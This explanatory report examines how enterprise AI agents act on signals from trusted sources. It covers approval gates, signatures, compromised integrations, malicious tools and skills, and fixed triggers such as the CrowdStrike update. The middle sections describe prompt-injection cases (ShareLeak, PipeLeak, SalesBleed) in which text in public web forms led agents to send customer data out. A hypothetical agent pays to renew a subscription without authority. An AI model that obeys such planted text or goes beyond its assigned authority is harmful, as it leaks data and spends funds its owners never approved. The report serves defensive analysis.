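# Human approval and autonomous action when enterprise AI agents rely on trusted sources

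## What does it mean for an enterprise agent to act on a trusted source?

An enterprise AI agent is a program in which a language model reads business information, decides what to do and acts through the company's own systems, for example by paying an invoice, restarting a server or closing a support ticket. Some of this work starts without a request from a person. Instead, a message from a supplier portal, a monitoring system, a ticket queue or a partner's service triggers the agent, because the company decided beforehand to rely on that source. This saves labour when the source is right, but if the source is mistaken or an attacker controls it, the agent acts on false information with the company's permissions. The company therefore has to decide which actions should wait for a person's approval, how much protection that approval gives, and how else to limit the damage.

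### Agents, tools and signals

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies describe an agent as a central AI model connected to external tools, external data sources, a memory and a planning workflow. The model interprets the state of the world, makes decisions and takes actions. A tool is a function in other software that the model can call, for example to look up a purchase order or submit a payment. The model itself only produces text, so ordinary software called the harness turns its tool request into a real call and returns the result to the model.

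A signal is any message, record, alert or tool result that an agent or workflow receives and may act on. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* describes an example in Copilot Studio, the company's product for building agents. An event in a connected system generates a package of data, a connector passes the package to the agent, and the agent starts work without user input. In this report, an endpoint is the service address through which a source sends signals or receives requests, not a laptop or phone.

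The response to a signal depends on the system the company has built to receive it. With a fixed trigger, a given signal always starts the same preset action. In an autonomous loop, a language model reads the signal, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until it judges the task done. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* draws a similar distinction on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 1, neither the input nor the model's output can change the order of the steps, so an engineer can trace every route that data may take before the system runs. At level 3, the model freely chooses whether, when and how to use its tools, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of steps. For every level above 0, NVIDIA advises starting by finding the points where untrusted data can enter, and a company is unlikely to count a source it trusts among them.

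A trusted source is a system whose signals a company has decided to act on without checking each one. The engineering company ABB asks its vendors to keep their bank details up to date in an online portal. ABB's *Update of vendor details* gives two reasons: only an authorised person at the vendor can make the change, which reduces the risk of fraud, and the update is quick because it does not depend on an ABB buyer. These reasons are sensible, but neither concerns whether the new account number is correct.

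### An invoice example

In a fictitious example, a company pays 200 invoices a day, averaging $5,000 each. It takes its suppliers' bank details from a supplier portal, a website where suppliers maintain their own records. One morning the portal sends a message with a new account number for one supplier. From then on, every payment to that supplier will go to the new account. If the account belongs to a thief, the company loses $5,000 on an average invoice and may still owe the supplier the money. Fraud using false payment instructions is old and doesn't require AI. IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, put 2025 losses from business email compromise, the wider class of fraud, at $3 billion.

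The company can place a person at different points along the path from message to payment.

An approval gate stops a proposed action from running until someone accepts it, which is what "human in the loop" usually means. Gates on bank details are ordinary business practice and predate agents. According to the Bank of England's *Entering Bank Account Details*, a supplier's edit to its profile in the Bank's portal only creates a change request, which a Bank employee must approve before the edit takes effect. Oracle's *Review Supplier Bank Details* describes software that holds an update in a separate table until an authorised approver accepts it, while the previously approved details stay active. An established supplier is therefore still paid at its old account while the request waits. A new supplier has no old account, and the software rejects its invoices until someone approves the details.

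After-the-fact review lets the action run first. *Not all humans in the loop are equal*, an essay in the marketing-technology newsletter chiefmartec, uses "human on the loop" for an agent that keeps running while a person monitors it and can intervene. Red Hat's *Classifying human-AI agent interaction* uses "human behind the loop" for audits after the process has finished. Both count as after-the-fact review because the first payment can leave before anyone has looked at it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list auditing together with reversibility, which matters because finding a bad payment helps only if the bank can still recover the money.

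The remaining possibility is that the agent acts with neither. Nobody at the company routinely checks the change, so the company learns of a problem from outside, probably when the supplier asks why it has not been paid.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. This is a useful measure for comparing these arrangements. If the change of account requires approval, the maximum completed effect is a pending request. If there is instead a review at the end of each day, it is every payment made to that supplier between the change and the review. With neither, the payments continue until somebody complains.

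### Four meanings of "trusted"

An engineer who calls the portal trusted may have any of four things in mind about its message:

- it came from the claimed sender (authenticity);
- nobody altered it on the way (integrity);
- its content is true;
- the sender may order this action (authority).

Cryptography can be used to check a message's authenticity and integrity. Many services deliver signals as webhooks, which are messages that the sender's server posts to the receiver's endpoint when something happens. In the common scheme that Deno's *HTTP server* demonstrates, the two sides share a secret. The sender combines the message body with the secret in a one-way calculation and attaches the resulting code. The receiver repeats the calculation on the message as it arrived and compares the codes. Someone without the secret cannot produce a matching code, and changing one digit of the account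 number would change the code.

Even these two guarantees have conditions. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), the internet standard for signing web messages, describes how they can fail. A signature protects only the parts of the message that it covers, and it does not cover the body directly. To protect the body, the sender has to sign a digest of it (a short fingerprint), and the receiver has to check that digest against the body that arrived. An attacker can capture a signed message and send it again, unless the signature carries an expiry time or a value that the receiver accepts only once. Anyone who steals the signing key can produce valid signatures, and if both sides hold the same secret key, a thief who breaks into the receiver can forge messages from the sender. A valid signature therefore establishes only that someone holding the key signed the covered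 parts of the message.

An access token is a string that a program presents to a service in place of a password. In its simplest form, it only identifies the caller, and the encrypted connection has to protect the message. As Backman and colleagues point out, that connection may end at a gateway, which then opens another one to the application, so encrypting both connections does not guarantee that the message arrives as the sender wrote it.

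Neither device shows that the content is true. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a draft of a standard for signed digital credentials that was final by May 2025 (W3C, *Verifiable Credentials Overview*, 2025), states in its definition of "verifiable" that being able to verify a credential does not imply that its claims are true. In the invoice example, suppose that a thief logs in to the portal with the supplier's stolen password and enters his own account number. The portal stores the wrong number and sends it out in a message with a valid signature. The same thing happens if a supplier's clerk mistypes a digit.

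Some companies also ask for evidence that the content is correct. HSBC's *Changing your bank account details in Coupa* tells suppliers to upload a letter on company letterhead confirming the new account and then submit the change for approval. The approver can read the letter, but it is uploaded through the same portal login used to enter the account number, so a thief who controls the login can supply both.

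Authority depends on the company's own rules. The Bank of England lets a supplier request a change but reserves the decision for its staff, while another company might let the same message change the payment record immediately. A token can carry limited authority, such as permission to submit supplier updates, but somebody still has to decide whether a submitted update may redirect tomorrow's payments. More generally, OpenAI points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised there.

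This gap widens with agents because the sender of a signal is often not the holder of the permissions. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* notes that anyone publishing an event-triggered agent is first warned that the agent uses its author's credentials. The sender of the event therefore needs no right to make payments, because the agent can use the rights of the employee who built it. Security engineers call the abuse of this arrangement a "confused deputy". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the hypothetical example of a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted identity carried out every step.

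### The same signal with an employee, software and an agent

OpenAI's guide compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent handle the same invoice workflow. The employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and the vendor's record, notices unusual details and decides whether to proceed or escalate. Conventional software applies fixed validation and payment rules consistently and at scale, but stops when an input falls outside them. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use and adapts when information is missing.

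OpenAI then supposes that a subscription to a document-signing service, which invoice processing depends on, is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it would be a new commitment and escalates. The software stops because no rule allows the renewal. The agent may infer that renewal supports its task and attempt the payment. Even if the vendor and amount are within the permitted limits, nobody gave the agent authority to sign a contract for the company. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to its assigned task and requiring independent approval for anything beyond it.

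The changed bank account is a harder case than the subscription. If the company has given the agent the job of recording suppliers' new details and paying their invoices, both steps fall inside the task, and a limit on the task stops neither. (OpenAI's closing checklist would catch them on other grounds, since it asks for an independent check before an agent sends funds or changes records.)

An accounts clerk who receives the portal's message may notice that the new bank is in another country, remember that the supplier never mentioned moving, and call someone she knows at the company. Or she may see a routine notice from the usual portal and enter the new account number. OpenAI uses the watchful employee as an illustration and gives no figures on how often real clerks notice.

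The software checks the signature, finds the supplier in its records, confirms that the account number has the right format and replaces the old number. The program that halted at the subscription doesn't halt here, because a thief's account number also has the right format. It would halt only if someone had written a rule, like the one in Oracle's software, that holds every change of bank details for approval.

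The agent might open the supplier's past invoices and find a different account number, a mismatch that a format rule does not check for. But it might also dismiss the mismatch, because a real change of account would produce one too. Querying the portal for confirmation would return the same false number. OpenAI advises companies to assume that retrieved content and tool responses are untrusted and to prevent them from authorising consequential actions on their own. For this company, that would mean treating the portal's message as a claim that still needs checking, and giving up some of the convenience for which it connected the portal.

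The portal's message is authentic, so who or what should notice that it is false?

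## How can a trusted source be compromised?

The portal's false message looks the same as a genuine notice that the supplier has changed banks. This is typical of a compromised source. Such a source is trusted, but an attacker can write, alter or time its signals while they still arrive through the genuine channel. The attacker can steal the credentials that identify a sender, change a tool that the company has already installed, or type text into a form that feeds a trusted record, all without breaking a signature or an encrypted connection. These methods give the attacker control over different things and leave different checks intact.

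### Stolen credentials of a genuine integration

Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites, made by the software firm Salesloft. Many companies that use Drift connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support tickets. The connection uses OAuth, a standard that lets an administrator give one application access to another without sharing a password. Drift receives an access token for each company, and a refresh token that lets it get new access tokens without asking the administrator again.

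In August 2025 an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many customers' Salesforce systems. Google's investigators published an account that month (Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Salesloft's *Trust Center*, a page of security notices, later added the findings of Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates breaches. Together they give this timeline:

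| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The attacker has access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. He downloads material and adds a guest user. |
| Before 8 August | He enters Drift's cloud environment and takes customers' tokens. |
| 8 to 18 August | He exports data from customers' Salesforce systems. |
| 9 August | He reads email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. |
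| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke the tokens that link Drift to Salesforce. |
| 26 August | Google publishes its warning. |
| 28 August | Google extends the warning to every integration connected to Drift. |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline. It returns on 16 September. |

Google's account doesn't give the number of victims, but its investigators told The Hacker News (2025) in August that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. A September article in The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact and that nobody yet knew how the attacker had got into the GitHub account.

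A customer's token let the attacker do whatever that customer had allowed Drift to do. He requested accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched the exported text for passwords and cloud access keys. Larsen and colleagues judge that collecting such credentials was his main aim. If an employee had pasted a password into a support ticket, the attacker could use it to enter a second system, which might also be a trusted source.

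The customer's Salesforce system received requests from an application that an administrator had approved. The token was valid and its permissions covered the requests. Nobody had altered the requests in transit, and Salesforce's platform had no flaw to patch. The requests would have passed checks of authenticity, integrity and authority.

The requests did differ in where they came from. Many arrived through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and some carried the name of a bulk-download program. Salesloft has a list of the internet addresses that genuine Drift traffic uses, and it told partners to treat any successful connection from another address as suspect. A customer that had enforced such a list beforehand would probably have blocked the requests. Clari, which has since combined with Salesloft, now recommends this restriction to its own customers. But the attacker had been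 inside Drift's cloud environment, and requests sent from there might have come from an approved address.

Customers also depended on the compromised supplier for news of the compromise. Salesloft revoked the tokens two days after the known data theft ended. Its notice of 20 August asked administrators to reconnect Drift but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not indicate that anyone had already stolen the tokens. The notice also said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Eight days later, Google reported that the compromise extended to other integrations. Until then, a company that relied on the notice could have kept trusting a connection whose token the attacker held.

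Both accounts describe an attacker who read data, and neither reports that the attacker sent false signals to make a customer's agent act. The case is therefore evidence that thieves can take over a trusted connection at scale, but only indirect evidence about what agents do next. With a token that permits writing, a thief could change records as easily as this attacker read them.

In the invoice example, the equivalent would be stealing the portal's own signing key. A thief with one supplier's password can redirect that supplier's payments, but one with the portal's key can send valid messages about any supplier, putting all 200 of the day's invoices at risk.

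### A tool that turns harmful after adoption

An agent's tools are also trusted sources, because the agent acts on the results they return. Unlike a supplier's message, tools run with the company's permissions. Developers often connect tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and anyone can publish a package that uses it.

In September 2025, the security firm Koi Security reported that one of these packages, postmark-mcp, was secretly copying its users' email to an outside address. The package let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark, but Postmark had not published it. Earlier versions had worked as advertised, and an update added the copying.

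The publisher controlled code that ran on the user's side of the connection. A company that had installed the package would have seen its agent send the right message to the right recipient. The package kept its name and publisher, the delivery service accepted the company's genuine credentials, and a test of whether mail arrived would have succeeded. Even a careful review of the code at adoption would have found nothing, because the harmful part was added later. Catching it required comparing the new version with the old one or noticing the additional recipient in the outgoing mail.

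The same weakness exists wherever companies accept updates automatically. Attackers altered tj-actions, a component that many software projects run when they build their code. A well-meaning supplier can do similar damage with a faulty update.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call the missing guarantee "tool integrity". It requires a component to do only what it advertises, without reading unrelated files, contacting undeclared addresses or running additional commands. Postmark-mcp violated tool integrity because it advertised sending the email but not the copy. Qu and colleagues find that most defences for general-purpose agents leave tool integrity out because their designers assumed that tools would behave as described. Those defences check which tool the agent calls and with what arguments, both of which were correct in this case.

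An attack through a skill may not need harmful code. A skill is a package of written instructions, code and other files that equips an agent for a particular kind of task. Once someone has installed it, the agent can load it for any later task that seems to need it. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how far the contents of a skill can steer 11 open-source agents, eight of them with more than 10,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity.

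They began with the agents' source code and traced 1,566 possible paths from the text of a skill to a sensitive operation, such as running a command, changing a file or contacting a network address. A path in the code does not prove that an agent will follow it. The researchers therefore wrote test skills containing a unique marker, installed them and ran the agents. They counted a path as confirmed only if the agent reached the operation along the expected route and the marker appeared in what it passed to that operation. A separate check then looked for an observable harmful effect. This procedure yielded 104 vulnerabilities. In one of them, the user asked the agent only to use a skill and follow its instructions, and the agent ran a command that the skill's author had chosen. (For the test, the command did nothing worse than write a marker file.)

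When Wang and colleagues gave the agents the same text as an ordinary prompt instead of installing it as a skill, only 33 of the 104 vulnerabilities remained exploitable. Much of the danger therefore came from how the agents handle installed skills, not from the wording alone. OpenClaw, one of the agents in the study, gives its model standing instructions to read and follow the skill that matches a task. The researchers also found that when an agent's software takes into account that content came from a skill, it does so only to grant permission.

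The researchers ran 2,963 trials with 633 real skills from public marketplaces to see whether ordinary skills reach the same weak points. In 743 trials (25.1%), the agent followed a vulnerable path. That figure measures exposure, since a legitimate skill can have good reason to run a command. The researchers then made small malicious edits to some of these skills and achieved 15 complete attacks. Most of the agents offered approval settings, but these did not cover every path.

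The study assumes that the harmful skill is already installed, so it doesn't measure how often a company would adopt one. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier count of 157 malicious skills in circulation, and Qu and colleagues describe a campaign that planted more than 1,000 on a single marketplace, ClawHub. They add that users of such systems often install skills themselves, with no central review. A company that allows only its IT department to install skills is less exposed than these figures suggest, though a review on the day of installation would still miss a harmful change made later, as with postmark-mcp.

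### An outsider's text inside an authentic record

Companies also invite strangers to write into their systems. A visitor fills in a contact form or comments on a request, and the text goes into a customer record that an agent later reads. The visitor can use this for prompt injection, which is text in the material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one body of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

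In April 2026 the start-up Capsule Security disclosed two weaknesses of this kind, ShareLeak in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and PipeLeak in Salesforce's Agentforce, another product for building agents. Capsule had a reason to make the findings sound alarming, because it sells software that blocks unsafe agent actions and, as Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) shows, published them together with its commercial launch. The fullest account of the tests is VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), which relies largely on Capsule for the technical details.

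The ShareLeak attack began with a public form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and lists. The attacker controlled only the text in a comment field. In Capsule's tests, Copilot Studio added that comment to the agent's instructions without filtering it. The comment imitated a system instruction, and the agent followed it, looking up customer data in connected lists and emailing the data to an outside address.

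A company attacked this way would have seen a submission that did come through the form and, later, an email from its own agent. Because the agent had permission to send email, Outlook accepted the message and the data-leak monitoring software raised no alarm. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious during the tests, but the data still left. A warning like this gives a reviewer something to find afterwards, but it doesn't hold the action for approval.

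Capsule discovered the weakness on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and deployed a patch on 15 January 2026. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, gives it a severity of 7.5 out of 10. According to a copy of the advisory data in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), Microsoft rated the problem critical and knew of no exploitation by real attackers. The same data list the effect on confidentiality as "high" and on integrity as "none", which fits an agent that leaked records without changing any. The integrity rating could be much higher for an agent that maintains bank details.

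The leak that VentureBeat's article describes took place in Capsule's tests, and the article reports no successful attack after January, though its title could suggest that the patch failed. Claw Times, a news site that draws on the article, claims that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration" but offers no further test to support this.

PipeLeak followed the same pattern through a public lead form, where potential customers leave contact details. According to Capsule, the attacker needed no login, and the employee whose work triggered the agent saw no sign that data had left. Capsule also found no limit in its tests on how many records the agent would send. VentureBeat noted that Salesforce had published no advisory and had recommended a human in the loop. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, objected that if a person must approve every operation, "It's just a human clicking through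 the agent's actions." CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reported that Salesforce described the leak as specific to a customer's configuration and pointed to human approval as an optional control.

Claw Times reports that, after VentureBeat's article appeared, a Salesforce spokesperson said the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had switched on human confirmation by default for agents' email actions. The change is plausible, and narrower than the approval of every operation that Paz objected to. But the evidence is second-hand, from a site whose claim about Microsoft's patch goes beyond its source. A company that uses Agentforce should check its own settings before relying on this default.

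Even if the report is right, requiring confirmation of emails blocks only one way of sending data out. In 2025 the security firm Noma had already used a Salesforce web form to plant instructions for Agentforce, in an attack called ForcedLeak, according to Salesforce Ben. Salesforce responded by limiting the web addresses the agent could contact to a list, which PipeLeak got round by using email. In September 2026 Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* reported a further attack, SalesBleed, found by researchers at Zenity Labs. It started with the same type of form but sent the data out through network lookups that evaded the control on web addresses, and it needed no email and no click from an employee. Zenity reported the problem in June, two months after email confirmation is supposed to have become the default, and Salesforce fixed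 it on 18 August.

Salesforce's responses to ForcedLeak and SalesBleed, and the reported change after PipeLeak, all restrict how data can leave. Strangers can still submit text, because collecting it is the purpose of a lead form. Zenity's researchers say the risk exists for any agent that reads outsiders' records, displays links or images from them, and has access to sensitive data.

The supplier portal may also give outsiders a way to reach the company's agent. If the portal has a "remarks" field and passes its contents to the agent, anyone who can register as a supplier can write to the agent, and the portal's signature will correctly confirm that the remark came from the portal.

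### False instructions and false data

A compromised source can give the agent a false instruction, such as a remark with an order to pay an additional invoice, or false data, such as a wrong account number. Either could come from a thief with the portal's key, a malicious tool or a stranger using a web form. Many defences for agents look for instructions, so they may miss false data.

Qu and colleagues set out four properties that an agent system needs for its actions to match what its user intended. One is tool integrity, which postmark-mcp violated. Instruction integrity requires that every action trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. An agent violates this property if it reads an email and obeys an order inside it to forward all files. But a user may deliberately delegate to outside content, for example by telling the agent to follow a recipe, and actions within that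 delegation are legitimate. Data flow integrity requires that information in a tool call comply with rules about where it came from and where it may go.

Judgment integrity concerns the agent's reasoning. Let q be the user's request, d the outside data that the agent must read, and J(q, d) the decision it reaches. An attacker adds some content δ to the data. Qu and colleagues call δ irrelevant to the task if it does not change the answer that a correct reasoner would give. For every such addition, the decision has to stay the same:

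J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Their example is a paper-reviewing agent that reads, inside a submitted paper, that leading experts consider the paper the best work in the field. The sentence contains no command and adds nothing to the paper's contribution. If the agent raises the paper's score because of that sentence, it has violated judgment integrity. An invoice agent would do the same if it skipped a check because of a remark about the supplier's excellent reputation.

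The definition does not cover the new account number, because the agent needs that number for its task and a correct reasoner with only the portal's record would use it. One could object that the agent ought to resist the false number too, because the supplier's real account, and therefore the correct answer, has not changed. The condition would then require something that no reasoner could do from the record alone.

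The other properties don't stop the payment to the thief either, because all four hold. The agent's assigned task is to record new bank details and pay invoices, so it is acting on an authorised instruction within a deliberate delegation. The portal is allowed to supply account numbers, so the data flow is permitted. The payment tool works as advertised, sending money to the account it is given.

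Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties together protect every stage of an agent's work. Their argument is persuasive for planted commands, biased reasoning, misdirected data and deceptive tools. It does not extend to a false fact from a source the company has authorised to provide that information, because the agent can carry out its user's intention perfectly and still start from a wrong premise.

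This limits what a company can expect from defences against prompt injection. A filter that searches incoming text for commands will miss a wrong account number, because the number contains no command. CaMeL, a defence that Qu and colleagues credit with full instruction and data flow integrity, takes the sequence of tool calls from the user's request, so outside text can't add steps. It would stop a remark in a supplier's record from creating a new payment, but it would not detect a wrong account number in an expected payment. The company could, however, write a rule that forbids the portal from filling in that field on its own. The same difficulty arises when a monitoring system reports a failure that has not happened, whether because of an attack or a mistake.

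A person or system can find the error only by comparing the number with evidence that did not come through the portal. Past invoices can't show whether the number is correct, so the check needs a second channel, which is a way to confirm a claim without going through the source that made it. For example, the company could call the supplier on a telephone number it had on file before the message arrived.

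## What happens when a fixed trigger acts on a bad signal?

If nobody calls the supplier, the company's systems act on the false account number, and the damage depends on what those systems can do. A fixed trigger is the simpler case, because its author chose the action in advance. In the invoice example, the rule replaces a supplier's account number whenever the portal sends a valid change, and the next payment run uses the new number.

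Someone who controls the portal decides when this rule fires, how often, and with which values. They can send the message an hour before the payment run, when the company has little time to notice. They can send it for one supplier or every supplier, with any account number in the right format. They can also hold back a genuine message, so that the company keeps paying an account the supplier has closed.

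But he cannot give the rule a new action. If the rule has no step for creating an invoice or emailing a customer list, no wording of his message can add one. A planted command like the one in Capsule's test form would remain text in a field and have no effect.

The rule also fails every time its condition is met, because it has no step for judging whether a change is plausible. A clerk who received ten changes of bank details in one morning might stop at the fourth and ask a colleague, but the software will make all ten unless its author included a check on the number of changes.

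### How much can the company lose?

Because the action is fixed, the company can put a limit on the loss:

maximum loss = harmful actions per day × days until detection × loss per action

Suppose the thief changes the account numbers for ten suppliers, each with two $5,000 invoices a day, and nobody notices for three days. The company sends the thief 20 payments a day, 60 in all, and loses $300,000. The thief has to send only ten messages, because each one leaves a wrong account number in the payment record and the company's ordinary payment runs keep using it.

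Changing one factor at a time shows how much each of them matters:

| Case | Harmful payments per day | Days until detection | Loss per payment | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten suppliers, three days | 20 | 3 | $5,000 | $300,000 |
| One supplier, three days | 2 | 3 | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| One supplier, 30 days | 2 | 30 | $5,000 | $300,000 |
| All 200 daily invoices, three days | 200 | 3 | $5,000 | $3,000,000 |

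The number of harmful payments cannot exceed 200 a day, because the rule can only redirect existing invoices. The rule doesn't limit how many days this can continue, which depends on whether anyone reconciles the accounts and how soon a supplier complains. Ten unpaid suppliers are more likely to complain quickly than one, so a patient thief might redirect a single supplier's payments for a month and take the same $300,000.

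These totals are estimates because the $5,000 is an average. A thief who can see the invoices would pick the suppliers with the largest ones, so an upper limit has to use the largest payment the rule can affect. A cap on payments or a hold on new accounts would lower that limit. Detection here has to mean the moment the company stops the payments, because losses continue until then even if a clerk notices something odd days earlier.

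### A false news report and ten minutes of trading

Some triggers act within minutes rather than days. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. According to SHINE's *Computers on autopilot trading rattle Dow Jones*, the post appeared at 1:08 p.m. and the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 1% within two minutes, from 14,697 to 14,554. The agency quickly announced the hack, and the index had fully recovered by 1:18. Fox Business' *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack* put the temporary fall in the value of the S&P 500, a broader index, at $136.5 billion.

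The U.S. Department of Justice later attributed the takeover of "a prominent media organization" and the false White House tweet to a member of the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that supported the Syrian government. An indictment announced by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Virginia named the Associated Press among the group's targets.

The post came through the genuine account of a source that many traders relied on. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014), a study of how opinions spread among investors, suggests that the agency's reputation and Twitter's verification mark led investors to trust the report without checking it. The mark certified who owned the account, but investors treated it as a reason to believe the content.

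It is less certain how much of the selling came from automated rules. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015) states as fact that trading bots used the tweet as a signal within seconds, but reports from closer to the event are more cautious. Fortune (2013) reported that a technology supplier had let trading firms feed tweets into their programs since 2009, and concluded that many such firms' computers had "likely" read the false one. Fox Business reported only that people in the market blamed automated trading, and *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* says that it "probably" contributed. About 4,000 people or programs also passed the tweet on in less than a minute, so many human traders could have seen it and sold. The speed of the fall and the existence of suitable software make automated selling plausible, but they don't show which orders came from programs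 that had read the tweet.

The $136.5 billion also overstates the harm. It measures the fall in value at the lowest point, and an investor who did nothing had recovered it all ten minutes later. The lasting losses fell on those who sold at the low price. In his statement *Meltdown Moments*, Chilton (2013), a commissioner of the US derivatives regulator, said that some people had undoubtedly "got caught, lost money and then couldn't get back in". He thought high-frequency traders had probably made money in both directions. The agency's denial corrected the price but did not reverse anyone's trade. An invoice company has the same problem if it restores the right account number after a payment has left.

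False reports moved markets long before computers did the trading. In *Statement of Chairman Gary Gensler before the Technology Advisory Committee*, Gensler (2013), the regulator's chairman, pointed to runs on the markets in the late 19th century, but he still took the tweet as a reason to finish his agency's overdue paper on risk controls for automated trading. An automated rule that sells on bad news leaves less time for a denial than a broker who has to read the report and make a phone call.

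### What can a company test in advance?

Fixed triggers have an advantage over people and language models because an engineer can work through their behaviour before anyone relies on them. The bank-details rule does so little that she has only a few cases to check. She can send it a message with a bad signature, one for an unknown supplier, one with a malformed account number and a valid one, and check each result. She can also write down the worst case, in which every supplier's account number is wrong and all 200 daily payments go to thieves.

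Her tests show that the rule does what its author intended, but not that the portal's next message will be true. They can also miss faults in the rule itself if the test messages are poorly chosen, as an accident at the security company CrowdStrike showed in 2024.

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each customer's computer. The company regularly sends the sensors small files that describe new attack techniques, and each sensor loads the files it receives. This is a fixed trigger, and the file is the signal. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27. Windows computers that received the file in those 78 minutes and ran a recent version of the sensor crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million devices were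 affected and reports disruption at hospitals and airlines.

The file came from CrowdStrike, and no attacker was involved. Nobody had altered it on its way to the sensors, so a check of its origin would have passed.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch between a new type of file, which had 21 fields for the sensor to compare with activity on the computer, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, because the sensor didn't need to read the missing value. The file of 19 July had a specific pattern in that field, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list in memory and crashed the operating system.

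CrowdStrike had tested this type of file with 12 automated test cases chosen to represent normal use, but every one had a wildcard in the 21st field. The type had also passed a stress test in March, and four earlier files had worked on customers' computers. A separate program that checked each file before release approved the faulty one, because the program was also built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. The preliminary review lists the March test, "trust in the checks" and the earlier successes as the grounds for releasing the file, but none of these had tested the field that failed. An invoice company that tested its rule only with honest suppliers' messages would likewise have no evidence of how the rule handles fraudulent ones.

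Customers could keep their computers one or two versions behind the latest sensor so that others would find faults first. But this setting applied to the sensor program and not to the files it loaded, so customers who used it could still receive the faulty file as soon as everyone else. CrowdStrike has since introduced gradual releases and given customers control over when the files arrive.

The recovery took much longer than the release. On 29 July, ten days after the release, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update, and this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. In the formula for the maximum loss, recovery time counts toward the loss per action, because a single file might have put each affected computer out of use for days.

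These findings are CrowdStrike's own, and it published them while two outside firms were still reviewing its code and procedures. They are credible on the main point because they describe a failure of the company's own testing. They also qualify the claim that a company can fully test a fixed trigger. A company can fully test a rule with four possible outcomes, but it can test only some of the possible inputs to a rule that loads a 21-field file into the core of an operating system, and an attacker would look for the untested ones.

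### When the preset action is to block someone

Defensive rules had the same weakness long before AI agents. Intrusion-prevention software watches a company's network traffic and can automatically block any address that appears to be the source of an attack. This rule is sensible if the address is genuine, but the sender writes the address into each packet, and the internet's basic protocol does not verify it. An attacker can therefore send packets that look like an attack and carry the address of a customer or business partner, causing the software to block that customer or partner.

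How easily an attacker can set off a fixed trigger depends on its condition. If the rule fires on a single packet, the attacker only has to forge one. Forgery is much harder if the rule requires a completed connection, because the replies go to the real owner of the forged address and the attacker normally never sees them. Some rules require no forgery. If software locks an account after several wrong passwords, anyone who knows the username can lock out its owner.

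The invoice company could create this problem while trying to solve the first one. Suppose it adds a rule to suspend payments to any supplier named in a fraud alert. If an attacker can send false alerts, he can stop all 200 payments, worth $1 million a day. He gains none of the money, but the suppliers go unpaid. The company may then switch the rule off, which would help a thief who was waiting to change the suppliers' bank details.

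OpenAI advises companies to limit automated responses to security incidents to "pre-approved, well-bounded containment actions". Suspending one supplier seems to fit that description, but 200 suspensions in a morning could do more damage than the fraud they were meant to prevent. To keep the action well bounded, the company also has to limit how many times the rule can fire and how long each suspension lasts.

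### When the rule runs whatever the source sends

The bank-details rule can only change an account number, and the fraud rule can only suspend a payment. A bad signal can cause only a few kinds of harm because the rule fixes the action and the source supplies only the values. This protection disappears if the preset action is to run whatever the source sends.

Many software projects have such a rule. The service GitHub Actions runs automatic jobs for them, such as testing the code after each change. Developers build these jobs partly from components that other people publish. More than 23,000 projects used one called tj-actions/changed-files, which lists the files that a change affects. A job can refer to a component by a version tag such as "v35", which anyone with permission to write to the component's code can move to different code. The rule is to fetch and run whatever code the tag points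 to when the job runs.

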